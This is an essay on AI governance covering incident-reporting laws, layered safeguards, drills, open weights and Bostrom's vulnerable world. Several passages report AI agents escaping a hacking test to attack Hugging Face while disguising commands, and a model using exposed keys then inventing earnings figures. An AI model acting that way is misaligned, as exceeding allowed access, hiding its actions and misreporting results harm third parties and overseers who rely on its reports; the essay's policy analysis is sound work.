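| EU AI Act, Article 55 | A serious incident involving a general-purpose model with systemic risk | "Without undue delay"; under the code, 5 days for a cybersecurity breach and 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | The EU's AI Office |
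| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A serious incident involving a high-risk system | 2 to 15 days, depending on the incident | The national market surveillance authority |
| OpenAI's framework | Misaligned behaviour that OpenAI judges worth disclosing | 6 or 12 business days, or none for complex cases | The public |

These deadlines depend on the company noticing the incident, so a developer that doesn't look for incidents has little to report. A duty to search old test runs every few months would close that gap. The laws in the table also require developers to report to a regulator, and none of these duties would have made OpenAI warn Services Australia.

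Arnold and Llerena doubt that the state laws covered the Hugging Face attack. When they wrote in July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. Wijk and colleagues have since found that some agents disguised their commands, which makes deception easier to show. But the attack injured nobody, and a company could still argue that it didn't demonstrate a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena's best point is that a regulator often needs the report to find out whether the conditions for requiring one are met. They would require companies to report unexpected behaviour, dangerous capabilities and security failures before any harm occurs.

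The attack may fall outside the EU AI Act's rules. The Act defines a serious incident by its result, such as a death, serious harm to health or property, or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure (DLA Piper, 2025). Four copied code repositories might not qualify. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, adds that the Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, and that Article 55 applies only to models already on the market, which excludes the unreleased model behind most of the attack.

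There are replies to both of Küsters' points. The exemption doesn't cover testing in the real world, although MLex (2026) reports that nobody is sure how this applies to a model that escapes from a closed test. It would be odd if the exemption still covered such a model, since exempting tests makes sense only while outsiders are safe from them. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to customers, also took part in the attack. A lawyer could still make a respectable case for not reporting, and the Commission could settle the matter with guidance. Küsters notes that aviation's independent accident investigators cover test flights as well as certified ones.

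### OpenAI's framework

On 16 September 2026 OpenAI announced its own rules in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Any employee can flag a case, and the safety and alignment teams investigate and decide whether to publish. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12, but sets no limit for complex ones.

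The framework requires reporting in far more cases than any of the laws. An incident can qualify without harming anyone or being part of a pattern, and the rules cover every stage from development to public use, according to Khaleej Times' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehaviour, vows transparency* (2026). OpenAI published six cases with the framework. In one, a model looking for earnings figures used access keys it had found exposed online, failed to get the figures, and made them up (ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*).

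The weakness is the track without a deadline, which is meant for complex cases, particularly those involving other organisations. The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026) reports that the Hugging Face attack would have gone on that track. The Medicare breach wasn't among the six cases, although OpenAI had known about it for at least five weeks. An investigation into someone else's servers may well take months, but the company needn't wait to issue a short notice that it has begun. Arnold and Llerena suggest the same two steps for the law: a simple notice at once and a full report after the company has dealt with the danger.

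### Lawsuits and candour

Suppose a company discovers a near miss that nobody outside knows about. If it reports the fault, 20 other companies can fix it and save $50,000 each, or $1 million in all. The report also creates a 10 per cent chance of a lawsuit that would cost the reporting company $5 million, an expected loss of $500,000. The company keeps quiet because it would bear that loss and receive none of the savings, even though the savings are twice as large.

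Companies have reason to fear that their incident reports will be used against them. California's complaint against OpenAI relies partly on more than 80 incidents that the company itself had reported. Weil's proposal to award punitive damages for near misses would strengthen this fear, because near misses without a victim are the easiest to hide. Under the European Commission's draft guidance, reporting should both give authorities early warning and hold providers accountable (Freshfields, *EU AI Act unpacked #30*, 2025). A company that expects to be held accountable will be slower to give that warning.

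Better reports wouldn't justify abolishing liability. A narrower rule would keep the report out of court but leave the facts available, so a victim could still sue using logs and witnesses. American law already bars lawyers from using the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports as evidence in suits for damages.

### How pilots report mistakes

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain, and all 92 people aboard died. The crew had descended too early after misunderstanding their clearance. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots but had no regular way to warn TWA's.

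The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, then set up a reporting scheme. Pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 the FAA handed the reports to NASA, which cannot punish pilots. A pilot sends NASA a signed account, and an analyst can telephone to ask questions. NASA then removes the name and returns the identifying slip to the pilot. It warns the industry about urgent hazards and keeps the anonymous reports in a public database.

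Pilots who report their own violations can also be protected from punishment. If the regulator learns of the violation in another way, it won't fine the pilot or suspend the licence, provided that the pilot filed the report within ten days, broke the rule unintentionally and has had a clean record for the past five years. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents, and the violation still appears on the pilot's record.

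NASA has received more than two million aviation safety reports, but they can't be used to measure how often incidents happen, because people choose what to report. NASA also doesn't verify most of them. Pilots have a motive to report that software engineers lack, since they are aboard the aircraft if it crashes.

A scheme for AI would need several things:

- A recipient that can't fine or sue anyone, separate from the regulator and from any attorney general
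- A law that keeps the report out of court and protects the employee who sends it, with no protection for deliberate wrongdoing or for hiding harm
- Analysts who understand AI systems and can call the reporter back
- Warnings to other operators within days, written so that a clinic's manager can act on them
- A separate duty to tell anyone whose systems or data the AI reached, which a confidential report doesn't satisfy

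Anonymity would be the hardest part. Removing a pilot's name from a report hides that pilot among hundreds of thousands, but a report describing 1,200 agents and an unreleased model could come from only a few companies. Arnold and Llerena suggest combining reports before passing them on, which helps hide who reported a common fault but does little to hide the source of a spectacular one. The scheme would probably work best for ordinary operators such as clinics. Thousands of clinics use similar agents and make similar mistakes, and few have a lawyer whose job is to read incident reports.

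### Three layers with one weakness

Reports also show whether safeguards fail separately or together, which matters more than how good each one is. Suppose an identity check, a permission limit and a monitor each miss 10 per cent of harmful attempts. If they fail independently, 0.1 per cent of attempts (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) get past all three, compared with 10 per cent if they all miss the same attempts.

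Now suppose that 5 per cent of attempts share a cause that defeats every layer, such as a stolen administrator's password. The thief passes the identity check as the administrator, has the administrator's permissions and can tell the monitor to ignore the alert. If each layer still misses 10 per cent of all attempts, it misses about 5.3 per cent of the others. Together, the three layers miss 5% + 95% × (0.053)³, or about 5.01 per cent of attempts, which is about 50 times the share the designer expected.

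| Number of layers | Attempts missed if failures are independent | Attempts missed if 5% share a cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.01% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 5.001% |

A fourth layer with the same weakness adds almost no protection, but halving the number of attempts in which that weakness is present would halve the failures. The designer should therefore list what each layer depends on, including passwords, suppliers, staff and AI models, and look for anything that more than one layer relies on. A monitor built on the same model as the agent it watches is an obvious candidate. The label "only a test" is another, because several layers may be switched off for a test. OpenAI's hacking tests ran without its customer safeguards or its reasoning monitor, so there was little other protection when the isolation failed.

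### Sagan on extra guards

The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that extra guards at a nuclear site can make it less secure. Each added guard might turn out to be a thief, or an attacker like the two bodyguards who killed Indira Gandhi in 1984. Guards may also leave the work to one another, and managers who feel safer may take more risks.

To illustrate the first effect, suppose there is a 20 per cent chance each year that an outsider tries to steal something. Each guard independently misses 20 per cent of attempts and has a 0.5 per cent chance each year of stealing it himself.

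| Guards | Theft by an outsider | Theft by a guard | Total, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0% | 0.5% | 4.5% |
| 2 | 0.8% | 1.0% | 1.8% |
| 3 | 0.2% | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| 4 | 0.03% | 2.0% | 2.0% |

The second guard is well worth having, the third barely helps and the fourth does harm.

But the middle column assumes that every guard has a key. A reviewer who can stop an agent but can't run it or copy its data adds very little to the risk of theft, so institutions can add people with the power to stop agents much more freely than people with access. Sagan's other two effects need different remedies. Each alert should belong to one named person, so that nobody can assume a colleague is handling it. And a clinic that buys a monitor shouldn't treat it as a reason to widen its agent's permissions. Under these conditions, Sagan's argument is a reason to limit the number of guards, but not to rely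 on only one.

### Drills

A designer can find shared weaknesses by asking a trusted team to play the bad operator, perhaps twice a year. The team should come from outside the group that built the controls. It uses invented records, attacks only machines the institution owns, and first checks that the test can't reach anyone else's. One or two managers know about the drill and can end it.

The team should test for both careless and malicious operators. In the clinic, a tester gives the booking agent a password with far too much access and asks it to clean up duplicate records. In another test, a tester logs in with the manager's "stolen" password and tries to copy the patient list. At a developer, the team might apply for a higher access tier with a forged letter of permission, then spread its requests over several accounts.

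The most useful measurement is the time to cut-off, from the first harmful action to the last one that succeeds. This period can continue after someone presses "suspend", because a login may keep working for an hour and another copy of the agent may still be running, as OpenAI found after the Hugging Face attack.

The likely loss is the time to cut-off multiplied by the agent's speed. An agent that copies 100 records a minute takes 4,500 in 45 minutes. With a cap of 100 records an hour, it takes 75. If the clinic can tolerate losing 500 records, it has five minutes to cut off an uncapped agent but five hours with the cap. Few clinics can promise to respond within five minutes on a Sunday night, so the cap is a better safeguard than trying to speed up the cut-off.

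Drills should cover reporting too. The team can send a fictional warning to the regulator's inbox on a Friday evening and see when somebody replies.

A few successful drills are weak evidence that the arrangement works. After 20 drills without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as about 14 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 0.1 per cent would take about 3,000 attempts without a failure. Software can test an automated filter that many times, but nobody can drill the staff that often, so any claim of 99.9 per cent protection for the whole arrangement is partly a guess.

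### A date when the rules lapse

Rules written for one generation of AI systems are soon outdated as new systems replace them. A sunset clause ends each rule on a set date, perhaps after two years, unless somebody renews it. Anyone who wants to renew a rule has to produce drill results and incident reports that support keeping it.

A useful rule can lapse through neglect. An American law that protects companies from lawsuits when they share information about cyberattacks expired on 30 September 2025, and Congress didn't revive it for about six weeks. An institution can avoid this by making permissions lapse instead of protections. If nobody renews the clinic's rules on time, its agent loses the power to cancel appointments and can only suggest changes. The clinic then has a strong reason to hold the review, and patients are safe until it does.

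### Results that should cause alarm

The number of reports is a poor measure by itself, because it can rise when there are more accidents or when staff report them more honestly. Planting some near misses makes the number easier to interpret. If the drill team stages 20 and staff report 12, they are reporting about 60 per cent, so 30 genuine reports suggest about 50 genuine near misses. This estimate holds only if the planted near misses are about as easy to notice as the real ones.

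| Measure | Result that suggests the design is failing |
|---|---|
| Planted near misses | Staff report fewer than half |
| Who discovers real incidents | Outsiders find them before the operator does |
| Time to cut-off | The likely loss is more than the operator or its customers can bear |
| One stolen password | It defeats two or more layers |
| Fake approval requests | Reviewers approve them about as often as real ones |
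| Causes of incidents | The same cause returns after a repair |
| Warnings from staff | Managers can't show what they changed, or why they changed nothing |

The thresholds are a matter of judgement, but the institution should write them down before the first drill, along with the penalty for missing one. Managers who choose the penalty after seeing the result will be tempted to impose none. If a stolen password gets through every layer, for instance, the agent could lose all permission to take irreversible actions until it passes the same drill.

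## Harm that cannot be undone

Drills and incident reports improve an institution by exposing small, repairable failures. They help much less if the first serious failure kills thousands of people, so an institution that handles ordinary accidents well can still be unacceptable.

### Ten thousand small risks

Suppose 10,000 operators use a capable model, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of causing a particular harm. Any one of them could probably run the model for a lifetime without causing it. But if their failures are independent, the chance that at least one of them causes the harm is about 9.5 per cent a year (1 − 0.99999^10,000) and about 63 per cent over ten years.

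If the harm costs $10 million, the expected loss is $1 million a year, or $100 per operator. The design succeeds, because an insurer can cover that loss and the institution can fix the fault before the next event. If the harm is a mass-casualty event such as an engineered pandemic, the same design fails, because the event is more likely than not to happen within a decade.

| Operators | Yearly chance for each | At least one event in a year | At least one in ten years |
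|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 9.5% | 63% |
| 10,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1% | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10 million | 0.1% | 1% |
| 100 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 1% |

To bring the ten-year chance down to 1 per cent, an institution would have to make every operator 100 times safer or allow only a hundredth as many. Experience couldn't confirm the safer rate in time, because 10,000 operators would have to go about 3,000 years without an event to show, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, that each operator's rate was below 1 in 10 million a year.

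Operators that run the same model may also fail at the same time. Years without a disaster would then be more common, but several disasters could happen at once.

### Popper's method needs survivable mistakes

Popper wanted to improve society by trial and error, changing one institution at a time. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies*, he argued that plans for a single institution, such as a health insurance scheme or an arbitration court, are fairly simple to judge, and that if they go wrong "the damage is not very great". In a passage quoted in Econlib's *Fine Tuning Policy*, the reformer makes a small adjustment, compares the result with what he expected, and adjusts again. Popper thought progress depended on recognising errors and using them critically, according to *Piecemeal Social Engineering*, an entry on encyclopedia.com.

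Learning by trial and error requires mistakes that people can survive and correct. If a clinic's AI agent loses a Friday's appointments, the clinic can restore them and narrow the agent's permissions on Monday. Survivors of an engineered pandemic might learn which safeguard failed, but they could not reverse the deaths.

Popper opposed redesigning a whole society at once because hardly anyone could judge in advance whether the plan would work or what suffering it would cause. Publishing a model that might help someone make a pathogen has the same defect, since everybody gets the model at once and nobody can take it back. His argument is also a reason for caution about creating a worldwide authority with the power to prevent such releases, because that would be a grand plan too.

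An institution can learn some of the lessons of a real disaster from near misses, drills and small trials. For instance, a developer might give a model to 100 vetted users before offering it to 10,000. This limits the danger if the harm grows with the number of users, but not if a single user can cause a catastrophe.

### What each instrument can still do

Irreversible harm weakens compensation more than it weakens other safeguards, because money can't help the dead and the company may be unable to pay the survivors. Charges that a company must pay before a disaster, such as fees based on risk or Weil's proposed damages for near misses, remain more effective.

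A ban after the fact also loses most of its value. Banning a fraudster after his first victim saves the nine others he would have cheated, but closing someone's account after he has used a model to make and release a pathogen saves nobody. The threat of prison isn't enough either. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) that a few people would cause mass destruction even at great cost to themselves, so deterrence would be inadequate even if the police were certain to catch them all.

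Learning from incidents survives only for near misses, since an investigation of the catastrophe comes too late.

Controls that act before the harm, such as refusing access or requiring a second person's approval, still work when the harm cannot be undone. So does monitoring that can interrupt the model before it answers.

Suppose an institution adds two preventive controls, each of which stops 90 per cent of harmful attempts. If they fail independently, they cut each operator's risk from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 million, which meets the 1 per cent target in the table. But if 5 per cent of attempts share a cause that defeats every control, adding more controls will not bring the ten-year chance below about 5 per cent.

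### Weights that nobody can recall

A developer that hosts its model can limit requests, repair a safeguard or withdraw the model. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, point out that the developer can do none of this to copies that people have downloaded. People can also remove a downloaded model's safeguards cheaply. Toh and Jain cite researchers who undid the safety training of Meta's open model Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200 of computing.

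A test of the published model therefore provides little information about later altered versions, and no mechanism ensures that anyone tests those versions before people use them. Toh and Jain recommend that the developer check whether the model's safeguards survive deliberate retraining. It would be safer still to assume that they won't and measure what the model can do without safeguards, because a malicious operator will run that version.

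As more developers have capable models, it becomes more likely that one of them will publish a dangerous model by mistake. Suppose 20 developers each have a model that is too dangerous to publish, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one publishes is about 64 per cent, even though all of them mean well. Bostrom calls this the "unilateralist's curse". When any member of a group can act alone, whether the action is taken depends on the member who most underestimates the danger.

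Stolen weights, like published ones, cannot be recalled, but they reach different people. Publication gives a model to defenders and researchers as well as criminals, whereas a thief can keep the model secret and use it while nobody else is preparing. People the developer trusts can also leak a copy. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) notes that Meta's original Llama model leaked online a week after the company made it available to researchers on request.

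Nearly all the protection against theft of a model's weights has to be in place beforehand. A developer can keep few copies, let few people near them and limit how much data leaves the machines that hold them. If the weights take up 1,000 gigabytes and the servers can send out only 10 gigabytes a day, copying the model over the network would take 100 days, giving security staff a fair chance of noticing. This limit doesn't prevent an employee from carrying the weights out on a drive.

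### What a few months can buy

Even if no one steals or publishes a leading model, other developers will probably publish something similar before long. The Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) that the most advanced capabilities are at most a few months ahead of those available to the public. Using an index that combines many tests, the research organisation Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open models trailed the best models by about three months on average. Anthropic forecast a longer gap for hacking, of 6 to 12 months before many other companies had models like Claude Mythos Preview.

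These estimates measure different things. Kapoor and Narayanan count paid access to hosted models as well as open weights, and Anthropic was predicting when its competitors would catch up, whether or not they published their models. The gap in the one skill that matters, such as designing a virus, may also be longer or shorter than the average over many tests. The gap would probably widen if the few companies that publish the strongest open models stopped doing so. On present evidence, though, tiered access and other restrictions delay the spread of a dangerous capability by months rather than decades.

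The value of a head start depends on how defenders use it. Suppose a new model finds 1,000 serious flaws in hospital software, and engineers can repair 150 a month. If criminals get a similar model after three months, 550 flaws will still be open. Repairing 300 a month would leave only 100, the same result as doubling the head start to six months. A government would probably find it easier to pay for more engineers than to slow down every other developer in the world.

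Kapoor and Narayanan would spend the time protecting places that lack good defences, such as schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies. Experts could use AI to look for weaknesses in these places' systems, and larger rewards could encourage outsiders to report flaws. For biological weapons, they want better screening of orders for synthetic DNA, tighter tracking of dangerous materials, and trusted experts to look for gaps by trying to make dangerous compounds with AI's help. Few of these projects would be finished in three months, so they have to begin before a dangerous model exists. The head start can help only with completing them.

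### The case for open release

Open weights have benefits that a hosted model can't fully match. Toh and Jain oppose publishing the most capable models, but acknowledge that open models let people work privately on their own computers, adapt them to neglected languages, and check their behaviour independently. A clinic could run an open model without sending patients' records to anyone. Bernardi and colleagues add that open release spreads decision-making power and makes it harder for a few companies to dominate the market.

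Narayanan and Kapoor also defend openness on safety grounds in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). When most software relies on the same few models, one flaw can endanger all of it, as when computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. If only a few companies can build advanced models, only their researchers have the deep access that much safety research needs.

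Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that safeguards inside a model stop much misuse. A model asked to write a persuasive email lacks the information to distinguish marketing from fraud, because the request doesn't include the rest of the plan. Email filters and browser warnings work whether a person or an AI wrote the message. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, publishing a model removes less protection than it seems to.

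Two precedents give their case some support. Programs that automatically search for software flaws have long outperformed people, and anyone can download them. They became mainly defensive tools, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. It later relaxed the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping.

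These examples concern software, where a company can repair a million machines overnight. Vaccinating a million people takes much longer, so giving attackers and defenders the same biological knowledge may help the attackers more. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that attackers also need materials, equipment and practical skill, and that controls on these work wherever the attackers got their instructions. That is a good argument for publishing a model that adds little to what attackers could find elsewhere. It is a weaker argument for publishing a model that could guide them through the practical steps, because it relies partly on attackers lacking practical skill.

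Bernardi and colleagues note that people have also already used open models to make sexual images of real people without their consent, and images of child abuse. A victim can't get such an image back once it has spread, though the damage doesn't threaten a whole society. The decision to restrict a model should depend on what it can do without its safeguards. Most models should pass this test easily, and the burden of proof should fall on whoever wants to restrict them.

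### Bostrom's urn

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back once they have drawn it, and Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided a black one mostly by luck.

Nick Bostrom's main example is nuclear weapons. Making one takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce. Bostrom imagines that anyone could instead make one with a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. Governments couldn't keep the method secret for long, because other scientists would rediscover it, and they couldn't remove glass and metal from the world. Even if only one person in a million wanted to destroy a city, thousands of people would be willing and able to.

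Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will eventually produce some capability that makes the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world changes how it governs itself. He defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a drop in global output of more than half for over a decade. He argues that the world is vulnerable because states can't reliably stop individuals from acting, no authority can reliably make states cooperate, and among billions of people some will want almost any outcome.

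A catastrophe can happen without malice. Bostrom also considers inventions that give states a reason to strike first, harms that build up from millions of small acts, and experiments that turn out to be fatal. He suggests that a race to build superintelligent AI could push a developer to launch its system before it is safe, for fear that a less careful rival will launch first.

He considers four remedies. Halting all technological development is unrealistic, and he thinks it would be a catastrophe. Slowing dangerous inventions and speeding up protective ones could gain time, but it wouldn't help for long if protection remained much harder than destruction.

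Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people who want to do harm might cut the risk from easy mass destruction by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how many attackers a future technology would require. If the number required could be anywhere from one to 100,000, with each tenfold range equally likely, halving the number of willing attackers would change the outcome in only about 6 per cent of cases (log₁₀ 2 ÷ 5). On the same assumption, even an identity check that kept out 90 per cent of attackers would prevent the disaster in only about 20 per cent of cases.

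The remaining remedies are much stronger policing and global governance. Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones. AI analyses the recordings and alerts an officer to anything suspicious. He calculates that watching the whole world, at about $140 per person a year, would cost less than 1 per cent of global output. A global authority would also have to make sure no state opted out.

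Bostrom claims only that nobody should be confident the hypothesis is false. He gives a reason for surveillance and world government but doesn't recommend them, since he leaves aside most of the case against them. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, is sceptical that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way, and warns against relying too heavily on governance. Bostrom's argument is strongest when read as a conditional claim that ordinary policing and deterrence would fail if mass destruction became easy. It includes no estimate of how likely that is, which matters for deciding whether to give up a great deal of liberty.

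### A gatekeeper that nobody can stop

An authority able to stop every dangerous operator would need to monitor them all and overrule any that resisted. If the wrong people controlled it, it would be the most dangerous operator of all. Bostrom accepts that a world government would be a single point of failure, because a captured one might never allow anyone to try an alternative.

Suppose the authority prevents every catastrophe that the 10,000 operators would have caused, but has a 1 per cent chance each year of being captured by people who abuse it. Over ten years, the authority replaces a 63 per cent chance of catastrophe with about a 10 per cent chance of tyranny, which many people might accept. Over a century, however, the chance of capture also reaches about 63 per cent. A good defence might have ended the threat from the operators long before then, but an authority with so much power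 would be hard to dismantle.

Bostrom's panopticon relies on human officers, some of whom might refuse to help a tyrant. But AI systems could replace those officers, as in an AI-enabled coup.

Bostrom thinks it may be necessary to build such a system before anyone needs it, since a dangerous discovery might leave only days or hours to respond. Its operators would keep it mostly switched off. He admits this creates "turnkey totalitarianism", but argues that a system designed carefully in calm times may be safer than one a frightened government builds in a crisis. As an example of what fear can produce, Kapoor and Narayanan cite the first draft of a US bill written after the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, which would have made it a crime to share any bomb-making information online. The version that became law covered only people who knowingly helped someone commit a crime.

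As one safeguard, Bostrom suggests requiring several independent parties to agree before the system operates. Suppose three bodies hold keys, and in any year each has a 1 per cent chance of being corrupt and a 5 per cent chance of wrongly blocking a legitimate emergency action.

| Keys needed | Chance of enough corrupt key-holders | Chance of blocking a legitimate action |
|---|---|---|
| One body holds the only key | 1% | 5% |
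| All three | 0.0001% | 14% |
| Any two of three | 0.03% | 0.7% |

Requiring all three key-holders to agree makes abuse very unlikely but also makes the system more likely to fail in an emergency. Requiring any two is better on both counts than trusting one body. All these figures depend on the key-holders being independent, which they wouldn't be if the same president appointed them.

The gatekeeper should also have as little power as possible. A body that can refuse a release but holds no models can't use them to attack anyone, although it could still favour some companies or punish its critics. Kapoor and Narayanan worry about official control over AI, and cite the US government's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. They want anyone who proposes extraordinary powers to specify the limits of those powers, for instance whether officials would have to approve every new model.

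### A ceiling, fewer operators or a delay

Toh and Jain propose a ceiling on capability, above which no one should build or deploy a system under any conditions, so there is no need to guess which customers are honest. In the earlier example of an identity check, the developer did best by serving nobody once the average malicious customer caused more than about $9.8 million of harm. A ceiling would apply the same reasoning to every developer.

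None of the measures available for setting the ceiling is very good. Toh and Jain describe the computing power used in training as a coarse guide that becomes less accurate as methods improve, so they give more weight to direct tests for dangerous abilities. Such tests can't reveal a danger that nobody has thought of. The ceiling also has to cover internal use, because a ceiling on deployment alone wouldn't have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI never intended to release the main model involved.

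Narayanan and Kapoor make the deeper objection that enforcement of such restrictions would have to reach ever smaller groups and become ever more intrusive, because the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and the cost keeps falling. A malicious developer could also ignore the rule. This suggests that a ceiling would work best as a temporary limit, while only a few companies can reach it and inspectors can visit them all.

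Having fewer operators reduces the total risk only if those who remain take more care or do fewer dangerous tasks. The table shows a ten-year risk of only 1 per cent with 100 operators, but if those 100 do all the work that 10,000 did before, and the risk depends on the amount of work, each is 100 times as likely to fail and the total is unchanged. Bostrom gives a plausible case in biology, where a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, rather than anyone being able to buy a machine to make it. For AI in general, having fewer operators would concentrate power and create the shared weaknesses that Narayanan and Kapoor warn about.

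Waiting a year before serving the 10,000 operators avoids that year's 9.5 per cent risk of disaster, but by itself does not make later years any safer. If people used the year to halve each operator's risk, the chance of a disaster in the following decade would fall from 63 to 39 per cent. The essay *AI Is Not Normal Technology* warns against slowing defensive capabilities while adversaries speed up offensive ones. A delay should therefore postpone wider access but let defenders keep using the model.

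### Resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor would put most of the effort into resilience, which means preparing society to limit harm and recover from it, whatever its source. Such defences still work after someone steals or publishes a model, which is their main advantage over gatekeeping. For example, if screening DNA orders stopped 90 per cent of attempts to make a pathogen, it would cut the ten-year risk in the table from 63 to 9.5 per cent, whichever AI model the attackers used.

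Bernardi and colleagues divide measures for limiting harm from AI into avoiding the harmful use, defending against it and remedying its effects. A company facing fraudulent emails could hide its staff's contact details, train them to recognise the emails, and plant false documents to mislead a thief who gets in. Remedies can't bring back the dead after a pandemic, but they can reduce the number who die. If infections double every three days, detecting an outbreak nine days earlier means only an eighth as many people are infected when the response begins.

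The approach depends on governments doing ordinary work well. Congress would have to provide money, agencies would have to cooperate, and somebody would have to warn thousands of hospitals and small firms in time. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the US federal government isn't known for competence at this, and suggest that this is why restricting a few AI companies looks so tempting. The places that most need their plan would therefore have the most trouble carrying it out.

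They also regard catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its makers didn't intend, as a speculative risk. They argue that companies test a system in less critical settings before trusting it with important decisions, so a dangerous one would fail early. The attack on Hugging Face challenges this view, because OpenAI's agents did their damage during a test. It also supports the view in part, since the failure was survivable and OpenAI changed its practices afterwards. But a much more capable system might do more serious damage during a test.

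Narayanan and Kapoor admit that some of their own proposals, such as encouraging open releases, could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They recommend pursuing these cautiously and being ready to change course. That is difficult with open weights, because a government that changes its policy can't recall models already released. Better outbreak detection, stronger hospital software and protection for whistleblowers have no such drawback, so it makes sense to start with them. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI but accepts that their policy conclusions may be correct.

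Bostrom and his critics come closest to agreeing on narrow controls over physical materials. He suggests stricter customer checks for companies that supply biological laboratories, and Narayanan and Kapoor want better screening of DNA orders. A DNA supplier that can refuse orders is also a gatekeeper, but it has no power over what people read, say or run on their computers. Screening works only while attackers have to order DNA from a supplier, so rules for machines that make DNA in an ordinary laboratory need to be in place before those machines become cheap.
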